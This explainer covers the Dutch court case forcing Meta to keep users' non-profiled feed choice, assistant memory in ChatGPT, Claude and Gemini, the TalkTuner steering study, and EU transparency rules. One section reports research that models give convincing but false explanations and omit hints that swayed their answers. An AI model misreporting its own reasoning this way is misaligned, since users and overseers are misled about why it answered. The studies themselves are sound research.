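| Instagram comments | Switch on the screen itself | Yes |
| Facebook home | Through the menu to another page | No |
| Facebook comments | Switch on the screen itself | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | No such version | No |

For Facebook Reels, Meta pointed to a search page, which the judge didn't accept as a substitute for a recommender system.

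The judge gave Meta two weeks to carry out two orders:

1. Keep a user's choice of feed in place when the user moves to another section, and when the user closes and reopens the app or website.
2. Make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on the four kinds of screen that had failed.

Each day that Meta failed to comply fully would cost it €100,000, up to €5 million. The profiled feed remained the default, although Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed* described the ruling as requiring a default feed without a personal algorithm.

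The judge refused to order the labels, the pop-up and the extra information about ranking factors. He or she also didn't decide whether Meta could remove functions such as direct messages from the chronological feed, because Bits of Freedom hadn't made a specific demand about it. Meta could therefore obey both orders and still offer a worse app to people who refused profiling.

### Meta's defense and three more months

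Meta argued that any orders should expire after the election, when the urgency would be gone, and that it could not make the changes in two weeks because they would take six to twelve months. Fabbri finds these arguments inconsistent and reads them as a sign that Meta never meant to comply. That seems too harsh, since lawyers routinely plead fallback positions that don't fit together. The time estimate is easier to criticize, because Meta reported the changes done on January 6, 2026, 96 days after the ruling.

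The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the orders until December 31. Meta had asked for a suspension until the end of January, saying that the changes affected the core of its systems, had to pass privacy and security tests, and needed approval from Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom replied that a temporary fix would be quicker, but the court thought it would save little time and carry much greater risks.

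It did so on October 28, the day before the election. The election had been a main reason for the hurry, but Dutch users still had the old design when it took place.

### The appeal

Meta's appeal at first challenged the finding that the company had broken the DSA, but Meta withdrew those objections one working day before the hearing in January 2026. It told the court that it still disagreed with the finding but would argue the point in full proceedings. That left mostly a dispute about urgency and deadlines.

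On March 10 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld both orders. It held that a claim to stop an ongoing breach of the DSA and protect people's freedom to gather information is urgent by nature, with or without an election. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for other campaigners, who can now cite it when they seek a fast ruling.

The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, partly because Meta would have reached the old limit so quickly. At €100,000 a day, that would have taken 50 days, after which continued disobedience would have cost Meta nothing more. Reaching the new maximum would take 100 days. Bits of Freedom had again asked for €100 million. For comparison, the Commission fined Meta €200 million in 2025 under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act.

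Bits of Freedom argued that Instagram users wouldn't understand that the "v" symbol leads to another feed. The court rejected this argument, finding it plausible that people recognize the symbol as a common sign for a menu. But people can recognize a menu without knowing that it contains a chronological feed. A usability test like the one Im and colleagues ran on Facebook's ad settings would have been better evidence than either side's intuition.

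Campaigners have overstated the judgment in one respect. Bits of Freedom (2026) quotes the court as speaking of Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct", and EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* says the court confirmed it. But in the Dutch text, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal put "gesteld" ("alleged") before that phrase. Because Meta had dropped the issue, the appeal judges never decided whether the DSA requires a lasting choice. Only the first judge has ruled on that question, and only provisionally.

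Bits of Freedom announced on May 21 that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reexamine the facts. The case was still pending in late August, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026. Fabbri suggests that a win for Bits of Freedom could set a precedent for Articles 27 and 38 across the EU. But because Meta's substantive objections are no longer part of the appeal, a ruling on urgency or procedure looks more likely. If Meta wins, it may be able to bring the old design back.

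### Checking the apps by hand

It is easier to check whether a company has followed an order about its interface than whether it has kept a promise to show fewer diet videos. A tester can select the chronological feed, read a few messages, close and reopen the app, and see which feed appears, without classifying videos or comparing averages.

The work still took months. Rejo Zenger, a policy adviser at Bits of Freedom, writes in the group's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) that the team first worked out what the changes could or should look like, then tested the apps repeatedly, with help from users, lawyers, technical experts and consumer groups.

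Their main difficulty was that Meta released the changes in phases, so users didn't all have the same app. Two months after many people got the new design, at least 4% still had the old one. Meta had told the appeal court that it was holding back about 4% of users until mid-March while it looked for bugs. The judges called this a small percentage but a significant number of people. Based on Dutch user figures, 4% would be roughly 400,000 people on Facebook or 330,000 on Instagram.

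Meta also often shows two versions of a screen to different groups of users to see which works better. When testers found an odd screen, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a fault or a sign that Meta had carried out the orders for only some users.

Testing a few phones can't settle that question. If 4% of accounts have the old design and testers pick 20 accounts at random, there is a 44% chance that none of them will show it. They would need about 75 accounts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Volunteers who follow a digital rights group are not a random sample, and Meta's experiments may change the screens between tests. An outside group can prove a failure with one good recording, but it needs many accounts or Meta's own records to show that everyone got the change.

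In August 2026 Zenger concluded that Meta now "appears" to comply with all the orders. The tests covered only the interface and did not check whether Meta had stopped profiling the people who switched.

Bits of Freedom and Meta were still discussing whether the changes had come on time. The penalty clause took effect on January 1 and covers incomplete compliance. If only the days until January 6 count, Meta owes at most €600,000. If withholding the changes from 4% of users also counts, the total would have passed the original €5 million limit on February 19.

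### How far the ruling reaches

According to EDRi, Meta changed its apps only in the Netherlands, so a user in Belgium could still have the old switch despite being protected by the same EU law. DLA Piper says that persistence is now the default expectation for all online platforms. That is prudent legal advice, since Article 27(3) isn't limited to the largest platforms, but it overstates how settled the law is.

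The Dutch government told parliament that the judge had interpreted existing DSA rules and not created a stricter national standard, according to a record from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the interpretation for every member state.

Meta's broader objection is that the matter belongs to the Commission and European regulators, not national courts. Fabbri calls this legally unsound. But EU case law hasn't yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA in court, according to a running summary of the act, updated in October, by Steve Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London. If the Court of Justice says they can't, groups elsewhere won't be able to bring suits like the one that succeeded in Amsterdam.

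Cost could also put others off suing. The appeal court refused to make Meta pay all of Bits of Freedom's legal expenses and instead awarded €4,697 at the standard rate.

For now, users in the rest of the EU depend on regulators. About a year after the 2025 complaint, Ireland's media regulator opened two formal investigations into Meta. Digital Watch's *Ireland and the EU intensify DSA pressure on Meta* reports that the investigations examine whether people can easily find and switch to a non-profiled feed, and whether the design steers them away from it.

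### Nobody has published how many people switched

DLA Piper asked in October 2025 whether users would all move to the chronological feed or stay with the profiled one, and Fabbri ended his July 2026 analysis with much the same question. The court documents and Bits of Freedom's reports contain no usage figures, and Meta doesn't appear to have published any. The Commission doesn't seem to know either, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research into, among other things, how often people switch to a non-profiled recommender system.

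Meta is well placed to answer this. The 4% of users for whom it delayed the change could serve as a comparison group if it chose them at random, but it hasn't said whether it did. Researchers who obtained the figures through Article 40 could compare the Netherlands with Belgium before and after January 6.

They would have to ask for the share of users whose home feed is non-profiled on a given day, rather than the total number of times users pressed the switch. Under the old design, one determined user might have pressed it eight times a day, whereas now a single press is enough. Total presses could therefore fall even as more people used the chronological feed.

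## Memory and personalization in ChatGPT and other AI assistants

Assistant memory is information about a user that an AI assistant stores, or retrieves from past chats, and uses in later answers. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep many details that users never asked them to store. This is nearly the opposite of the problem in the Dutch case, where apps discarded a choice users had made.

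### How a stored fact gets into an answer

Personalization mostly happens when the app adds material about the user to the text the language model reads before it answers. What a user tells the assistant doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which are the same for every user of that model.

If someone mentions in March that they don't eat meat and asks in June what to cook on Saturday, the model might receive the text below. The example is invented, and each company uses its own format.

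| What the model reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Answer helpfully and safely" | The company's instructions, the same for everyone |
| "Keep answers short" | Custom instructions the user typed into the settings |
| "User is vegetarian" | A memory the app saved in March |
| "My sister can't eat nuts" | A passage the app found by searching old chats |
| "Saturday: dinner, six people" | The user's calendar, a connected account |
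| "What should I cook on Saturday?" | The user's new question |

The answer might be a mushroom risotto recipe for six. Without the four middle rows, it could just as well be a long recipe for roast chicken with almonds. The user sees only the risotto recipe and may not remember the chat in March.

ChatGPT uses only some of the information it has about a user in each answer. It looks for personal context when that is likely to improve the answer, according to *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a person who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Memory can also add a user's location or diet to a web search before the model starts writing, so the answer is based on different pages.

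The last kind of adaptation needs no storage. A model reads the whole conversation each time it replies, so someone who mentions exam stress and asks for cheap train tickets may get answers suited to a student without ever having said they are one.

### What users can see and change

All three companies let people read and edit at least part of what their assistants store. The table is based on the companies' help pages and privacy notices from 2026.

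| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can read | A high-level summary, or a list of saved memories in the older version | A list of topics, each of which opens | A summary sorted into categories |
| How they can correct it | Edit the summary or delete saved memories | Edit or delete a topic, or ask in a chat | Edit the summary or type a request |
| Sign that an answer used personal data | "Sources" under the answer | Visible searches and links to old chats | Labels such as "Previous chats" |
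| Effect of deleting a chat | Separate saved memories can remain | Memories made from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize |
| Sensitive topics | Can appear if the user shares them | Off unless the user opts in | Gemini may use them |

Gemini's summary is the newest of these tools. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes categories such as relationships, work and interests, along with a history of changes. Google officially limits the feature to paying adults in the United States, but Keverenge could open it on a free account outside the country.

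Claude's controls are the most explicit about sensitive topics. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude by default doesn't store information about topics such as health, religion or politics. If a user turns these topics on, the app shows a notice each time it saves something about one. Claude doesn't save some information, such as immigration status and financial account numbers, even if the user asks it to.

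Deleting a fact can take several steps. To remove something from ChatGPT, a person may have to look in the memory summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If a fact came from an app connected to Gemini, Google tells users who want it deleted to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app. If they do only one, the fact can come back from the remaining chats or the app.

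Claude's older memory feature wrote a daily summary of past chats, and deleting a chat removed its contents from the summary. The redesigned version stores separate topics, which are easier to inspect, but Anthropic says that deleting a chat no longer deletes the memories made from it. Someone who deletes an embarrassing conversation could reasonably assume that those memories are gone too.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but leaves the source in place. A user could mistake it for a delete button, much as YouTube viewers expected "Not interested" to block a whole topic.

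### Adaptations without an entry

OpenAI also acknowledges that these displays are incomplete. The summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the app doesn't display individually. The "Sources" panel may not show every factor behind an answer. Even with memory switched off, ChatGPT can use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. That exception may well be justified, but the help page doesn't describe any way for users to see when it applies.

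Gemini's labels can be wrong as well as incomplete. Google warns in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* that the "Your saved info" and "Previous chats" labels may sometimes appear in error. By default, Gemini also uses a person's general location, which it can take from their internet connection or the addresses in their Google account, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

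The largest gap concerns what a model infers about users within a single chat. None of the help pages describes a place where users can see whether the model is treating them as young, rich or poorly educated. Deleting every stored memory wouldn't affect those inferences, since the model draws them from the conversation itself.

### What real memory records contain

The best evidence about stored memories comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, requested their chat histories under EU data protection law and donated them to the researchers. The team searched the files for uses of the tool that saves ChatGPT's memories and found 2,050 entries from 65 of the users.

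Only 84 memory entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask for one. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI's policy allows when information might be useful later. The 4% is probably a little low, because the team searched for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory" and could have missed requests worded differently, or perhaps those in Italian or German. Even if the true figure were three times as high, ChatGPT would still have created nearly nine in ten entries without being asked.

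OpenAI's policy also said that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, label the entries using the definitions in EU law:

- 28% contained personal data, such as a name or an economic circumstance.
- 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health.
- 52% described a mental state, such as a goal, an emotion or a belief.

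People with any memories had about 32 each, so even types of information that rarely appeared in entries could affect many users. More than half of the participants (54%) had at least one entry in a specially protected category, and 35% had one about their health. One entry recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

The legal labels are rough. When two of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. Because the category is rare, errors at that rate could change the 7% figure a lot. The 52% figure is more reliable, with 93% agreement, but it makes the entries sound more intimate than they are, because nearly three quarters of them recorded "desires", which include ordinary preferences.

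The team's main accuracy result is that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said. It is based on how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, which is a weak test because a false memory can reuse those words. The history also included earlier memories, so one memory could count as evidence for a later one. When each memory was compared only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

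In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the person's history. It rated 77% as stated directly or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The weakly supported and unsupported memories total about 185, or nearly three per person with memories. Some of these weren't ChatGPT's errors, because the facts were in uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

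ChatGPT's memory errors are easy to recognize. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana," which is a fair guess, but the user may have been buying a present. Another user asked it to change somebody's occupation in what looks like a piece of fiction, and ChatGPT saved the new job to memory.

Errors in Facebook's lists of inferred interests reassured some of the people Eslami and colleagues interviewed. ChatGPT's memories are much more accurate, so they would reassure users less. But Dash and colleagues compared memories with what people had said at the time, so their study can't show how many were still true months later. It also covers the older version of ChatGPT's memory, a list of separate entries. OpenAI now offers a version that continually rewrites a broader summary, which gives errors and inferences more chances to spread.

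Dash and colleagues also tried to stop sensitive memories from forming. They trained open models to rewrite a message before the user sends it, for example turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. However, the assistant also loses context that might have improved its answer, and anyone who reads the chat history can still guess why the person asked.

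### Whether deleted facts stop mattering

In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) told Gemini to remove the fact that its user had two cats. Gemini could then no longer answer how many cats there were, but it could still detect that the user had changed something about cats. This would be a poor result if the deleted fact were about a pregnancy.

An assistant's replies can preserve personal information that a user has deleted. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives an example of personal information persisting in ChatGPT after the user asked it to forget, and explains why deleting a message isn't enough. If a user writes "I'm vegetarian" and the assistant replies "Here are some meat-free ideas", a model can infer the fact from the reply even after the user's message is deleted.

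Summaries create the same difficulty on a larger scale. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested this with artificial user profiles and two kinds of memory. A flat memory holds only separate records, while a hierarchical memory also keeps higher-level material, such as summaries built from the records. The researchers deleted the record containing a fact and then asked for the fact directly. This recovered the fact in roughly two thirds of profiles with hierarchical memory and in none with flat memory. The fact also never came up in 200 clean comparison profiles.

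This was a controlled setup, not a test of ChatGPT or Gemini, and some types of profile allowed no recovery. Commercial assistants may update their summaries when a record disappears. Still, the result suggests a design trade-off. A short summary is easier for users to read than a list of hundreds of facts, but a system that builds summaries has to remove each deleted fact from more places.

Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, removed the stored traces of a conversation from inside Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The edited model disclosed fewer deleted answers than one instructed to forget them. But an attacker could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the conversation, possibly because the deleted exchange had already influenced memories stored after it. The main check covered only eight records, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

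Most of these tests check whether the assistant can still state or otherwise reveal the fact. Users may care more about whether it still influences their answers. A researcher could test that by telling an assistant on one account that the user is vegetarian, deleting the fact, and asking for dinner ideas in many new chats. A second account with no mention of diet would show how often meat normally appears. If meat appeared in 60% of the second account's answers and 30% of the first's, about 42 chats per account would usually be enough to detect the difference. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the large commercial assistants.

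### TalkTuner and the model's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses inferences about users that are not saved as memory entries. Its prototype, TalkTuner, displayed the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a panel beside the chatbot, and users could change each estimate.

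The team used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta that anyone could download, because they needed access to its activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. Each layer of this model produces 5,120 of them for every word or piece of a word.

To find out which activation patterns corresponded to which kinds of user, the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned trait, such as being an older adult or having a college degree. They then added the phrase "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and recorded the activations at the end of the phrase.

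On these recordings they trained linear probes. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In an invented example with three activations instead of 5,120, if x is (0.5, −1, 2) and θ is (1, 0.5, 1), the weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 2. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the panel would show 88% confidence in that trait.

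To change the estimate, the software shifts the activations along the direction the probe learned. In the invented example, moving two units against θ lowers the sum from 2 to −1 and the probability to 27%. The model then continues writing from the altered activations, with no new words added to the conversation.

Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes for this control, using the activations at the end of the user's own message. These worked better for steering and read the traits almost as well, with accuracies of 91% to 96% compared with 94% to 98% for the first set. The first set depends on the added phrase, which might have prompted the model to form an estimate it wouldn't otherwise have made, but the second set found nearly the same information without it.

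A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the team also tested whether the controls changed answers. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, with the trait set to opposite values, and asked GPT-4 which answer fitted which value. GPT-4 was right on 100% of the questions for age and education, 97% for socioeconomic status and 93% for gender.

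Some of the changes were disturbing. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights, changing the facts it gave rather than just recommending a cheaper option.

#### What users made of it

Nineteen people then used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise program, first with an ordinary screen and later with the panel, either alone or with its controls. After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. This was well below its accuracy on artificial conversations, probably because real people don't signal their traits as clearly as a model playing a role.

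The panel was less accurate for the women, averaging 58.6% over all turns, compared with 70.4% for the men. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as female. Although that classification was wrong, it explained the suggestions better than an accurate list of his traits would have.

Participants used the controls to run their own experiments. One set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match who she was. Nearly half of the participants found some bias.

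Participants wanted the feature, rating their desire to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7 and their desire for the controls at 6.0. But five found the estimates uncomfortable to see, and seven worried about privacy. Trust generally rose when the panel was right and fell when people discovered stereotypes, as it should if an explanation is informative.

The sample was small and unusual, with 16 students or researchers among the 19 participants, and a single session can't show whether people would keep using the panel. The control tests shifted the activations by a fixed, large amount, so they show that these estimates can change answers, but not how much an estimate contributed to any particular answer. The study also covered only one model, which is now old, and the method needs access to activations, which the companies behind commercial assistants have but their users don't.

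Later work has somewhat strengthened the case for a control like this. In 2025, Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues found that language models inferred people's demographic traits from stereotypical cues in a conversation, and that for some groups the inference persisted even after the user stated a different identity. Shifting the models' activations toward the stated identity corrected much of this. Telling the assistant who you are may therefore not always work, and users who try it have no way to see whether it did.

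### Why an assistant can't reliably explain itself

A user's easiest option is to ask the assistant why it gave an answer. Google's *Personalised help from Gemini* encourages trust in such explanations, advertising a model that "provides a summary of how Gemini personalises responses". Chen and colleagues had dismissed this approach in 2024 because language models often give convincing but false reasons for their output.

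When a user asks "Why did you say that?", the model generates a likely reply to the text in its context, as it does with any question. It doesn't look up a record of what caused its answer. If the context includes the memory "User is vegetarian" and the model suggested a risotto, "because you're vegetarian" is a likely reply even if it would have suggested risotto without the memory.

Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hidden nudge, such as a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models followed the nudges, which cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and wrote reasons that sounded relevant to the question. The team reviewed 426 explanations that supported a nudged answer, and only one mentioned the nudge.

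Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also often omit what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested two of them by asking questions with and without a hint. When the models switched to the answer the hint pointed to, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

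A stored memory is like such a hint because it is an extra line of text that can change the answer. But many of the hints, such as leaked answers, were things a model might have reason not to mention, whereas assistants often refer to memories openly. Both models are also long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants. A company could still use the same method to test its own memory feature, by counting how often adding a memory changes an answer and how often the assistant then names that memory as a reason.

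Self-reports still have some value. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues trained models to make choices using set preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of an apartment, without describing those preferences in words. When asked, the models could report the weights with some accuracy, and further training improved their reports. Later that year, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the concept about 20% of the time. Models seem to have some access to their own processing, but too little for a user to rely on any single explanation.

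For memory, the app can avoid the problem by listing what it put into the model's input instead of asking the model. ChatGPT's "Sources" panel partly does this. Such a list is more reliable than a self-report, but it shows only what was available to the model, and a listed memory may have had no effect.

The only direct way to learn whether a memory changed an answer is to generate the answer again without that memory. Gemini has offered users a version of this test through an option called "Try without personalization", which Google describes as a way to regenerate a personalized response. If the new answer is substantially different, personal data probably made the difference, but the option removes all personal data at once, so users can't tell which fact mattered.

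A careful user would have to repeat the comparison a few times, because models' answers vary even when nothing has changed. If the user turns off personalization in the middle of a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier messages, including anything the user revealed in them and anything the model infers from them.

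## Transparency rules that apply or are proposed for AI assistants

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have mostly decided for themselves which memory summaries, source labels and off switches to offer. EU law will soon have more influence over these choices for ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI assistant in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), when the European Commission classed it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the 45 million threshold.

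The extra duties start four months after the Commission notified the company, or by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The trade site PPC Land (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million users for the six months to September 30, 2026, up 54% from 120.4 million a year earlier. Both figures leave out people who only chat.

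### Whether ordinary chat is covered

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays an example from Politico in which the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when they then discuss whom to vote for. Because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, the DSA could apply to some parts of a conversation and not others without the user noticing.

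*EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that members of the European Parliament had asked months earlier whether search and chat were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. The designation didn't settle these questions.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They suggest that Article 34 could still cover ChatGPT's chat function. It requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which may include chat.

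Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even without web access, because it retrieves knowledge from its training much as a search engine retrieves pages from an index. But the EU's Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and a model answering from its trained weights does not search websites. The argument that chat is one of the search service's "related systems" is stronger because it requires only a link between chat and search.

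### Which articles reach ChatGPT

The table shows how far the DSA's main transparency articles seem to reach ChatGPT as a search engine.

| Article | Whom the wording binds | Does it reach ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| 26, reasons for each ad | Online platforms | Not through this designation |
| 27, main ranking parameters and feed switch | Online platforms | Not through this designation |
| 34 and 35, risk assessment and reduction | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes for search, unsettled for chat |
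| 38, an option without profiling | Very large platforms and search engines | Very probably, for search |
| 39, public ad archive | Very large platforms and search engines | Very probably |
| 40, data for researchers | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |

The "very probably" entries reflect a drafting flaw. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reprints the definitions, which describe a recommender system as one "used by an online platform" and an advertisement as something an online platform presents. Read literally, a search engine has neither, so naming search engines in Articles 38 and 39 would be pointless. *Recital 94*, part of the DSA's introductory text, supports a broader reading because it expects very large search engines to offer options without profiling too.

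The gap in Article 27 matters more. Article 27(3) requires a switch to be "directly and easily accessible". It also contains the phrase "preferred option", on which the Amsterdam court relied when it ordered Meta to make users' choices last. OpenAI could argue that Article 27(3) does not bind a search engine, and that a switch deep in the settings is enough. EDRi could answer, as it did in its YouTube complaint, that Article 38 incorporates the requirements of Article 27. No court has decided whether it does.

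Articles 26 and 27 might still apply through custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build and can publish for others. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that these make ChatGPT an online platform as well, because it stores content from users and makes that content available to the public. OpenAI could reply that custom GPTs fall under the DSA's exemption for minor and purely ancillary functions. Even if Lorente and Gardhouse are right, Article 27 would most naturally cover how ChatGPT ranks custom GPTs, not how it writes answers.

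If the Commission had classified the whole service as a platform, users would have received more explanation, but OpenAI might also have gained more legal protection. Platform law shields companies from liability for content their users upload, and Stan points out that the platform label would have implied that a model's output is somebody else's material.

For now, the older EU law behind the "main parameters" guidelines fills part of the gap by requiring search engines to describe what most affects their rankings.

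### What ChatGPT without profiling might look like

Article 38's option without profiling would most clearly apply to the part of ChatGPT that selects and orders web sources, because that part most resembles a recommender system.

Suppose ChatGPT has saved that a user is vegetarian, and the user asks for a good restaurant in Lyon. With profiling, the app might add "vegetarian" to the search. Without profiling, the search would be the same for everyone who asked that question. But if the model that writes the answer can still read the memory, it can leave out the steakhouses. An option to turn off profiling would make little difference to users unless it kept the memory out of both the search and the answer.

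ChatGPT has settings that come close to a version without profiling. Users can turn memory off or open a Temporary Chat, which doesn't use or update memory. Neither is labeled that way, and turning memory off also removes it from tasks unrelated to search. In its complaint against YouTube, EDRi objects to a similar arrangement, in which users must give up their watch history to refuse profiling.

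Inferences within a conversation are harder to exclude. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain their chemotherapy schedule reveals health information that the model has to process to answer. A workable rule could allow the model to use the current conversation and the instructions a user typed into the settings, but nothing saved or inferred from earlier chats. Auditors could check compliance fairly easily, but the rule would not stop the model from guessing that a user is poor and answering accordingly. When Chen and colleagues changed their chatbot's estimate of a user's status, its answers changed too.

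OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced how it will comply with Article 38. Its DSA help page explains how to report illegal content and contact the company, but doesn't mention an option without profiling.

### Ads beside the answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. On August 18, it announced that the ads would reach 31 European countries the following week (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). The ads appear below answers, and only users of the Free and Go plans see them. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems and don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

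In the United States, ChatGPT can use past chats and memories to choose ads if the user has personalization switched on. European users don't get personalized ads at first, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* describes an email in which OpenAI promised to ask people to opt in. Profiling for ads would then be off until the user turns it on, which is the default Christel Schaldemose wanted for feeds.

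Even with personalization off, ChatGPT chooses ads based on what the user is discussing. OpenAI excludes conversations on sensitive topics such as health and politics, but this exclusion depends on how well its software recognizes those topics.

Each ad in ChatGPT has an "About this ad" option. An explanation there could be as specific as "because you asked about sofa beds for a small flat", which is far more useful than Facebook's "adults in the United States". No independent test of these explanations appears to have been published. PPC Land lists Article 26 of the DSA among the rules that matter for ChatGPT's advertisers, but if Article 26 binds only platforms, the DSA may not require OpenAI to give a reason for each ad. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that people have already asked the Commission how transparent the ads are and how OpenAI targets them.

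The ad archive under Article 39 must show each ad's content, advertiser, targeting parameters and reach, and keep this information for a year after the ad last ran. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" about which conversations suit an ad, and the archive could list these. But OpenAI's system decides which conversations match, and the company can't publish private chats to show how. Benzaamia and colleagues found a similar weakness in Google's archive, which listed targeting choices the researchers had left to Google's software. The Commission has enforced Article 39, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its ad archive.

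Free users can also refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. When they reach the lower message limit, ChatGPT may show a banner offering to turn ads back on. The trade is reasonable, since ads pay for free use, but the offer comes when the limit is most annoying. In its YouTube complaint, EDRi asked for an end to nudges back to the company's preferred setting. The DSA's ban on manipulative design covers only online platforms, so it is uncertain whether a similar objection to ChatGPT's banner would have a legal basis.

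### Rights under data protection law and the AI Act

The GDPR applies to assistants of any size. It lets people ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, have it corrected, and in many cases have it deleted.

The right to an explanation of fully automated decisions is narrower, since it covers only those with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 27, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her too risky. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would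 have changed the result. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

The explanation the court suggested is faithful and actionable. An assistant's equivalent would be "without your saved income, I would have suggested the direct flight", which the company could check by regenerating the answer. But a flight suggestion or a recipe is rarely significant enough to trigger the right to an explanation. The right would matter more if, say, an employer let an assistant reject job applicants, and the employer would then normally owe the explanation.

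Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require them to disclose that the system remembers its users or adapts to them. The article also requires organizations to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data. The rule could therefore cover a voice assistant that infers someone's mood from their tone of voice, but it would not cover a chatbot that infers it from typed messages.

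Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right will probably have little practical effect before those dates, and it does not cover everyday chat.

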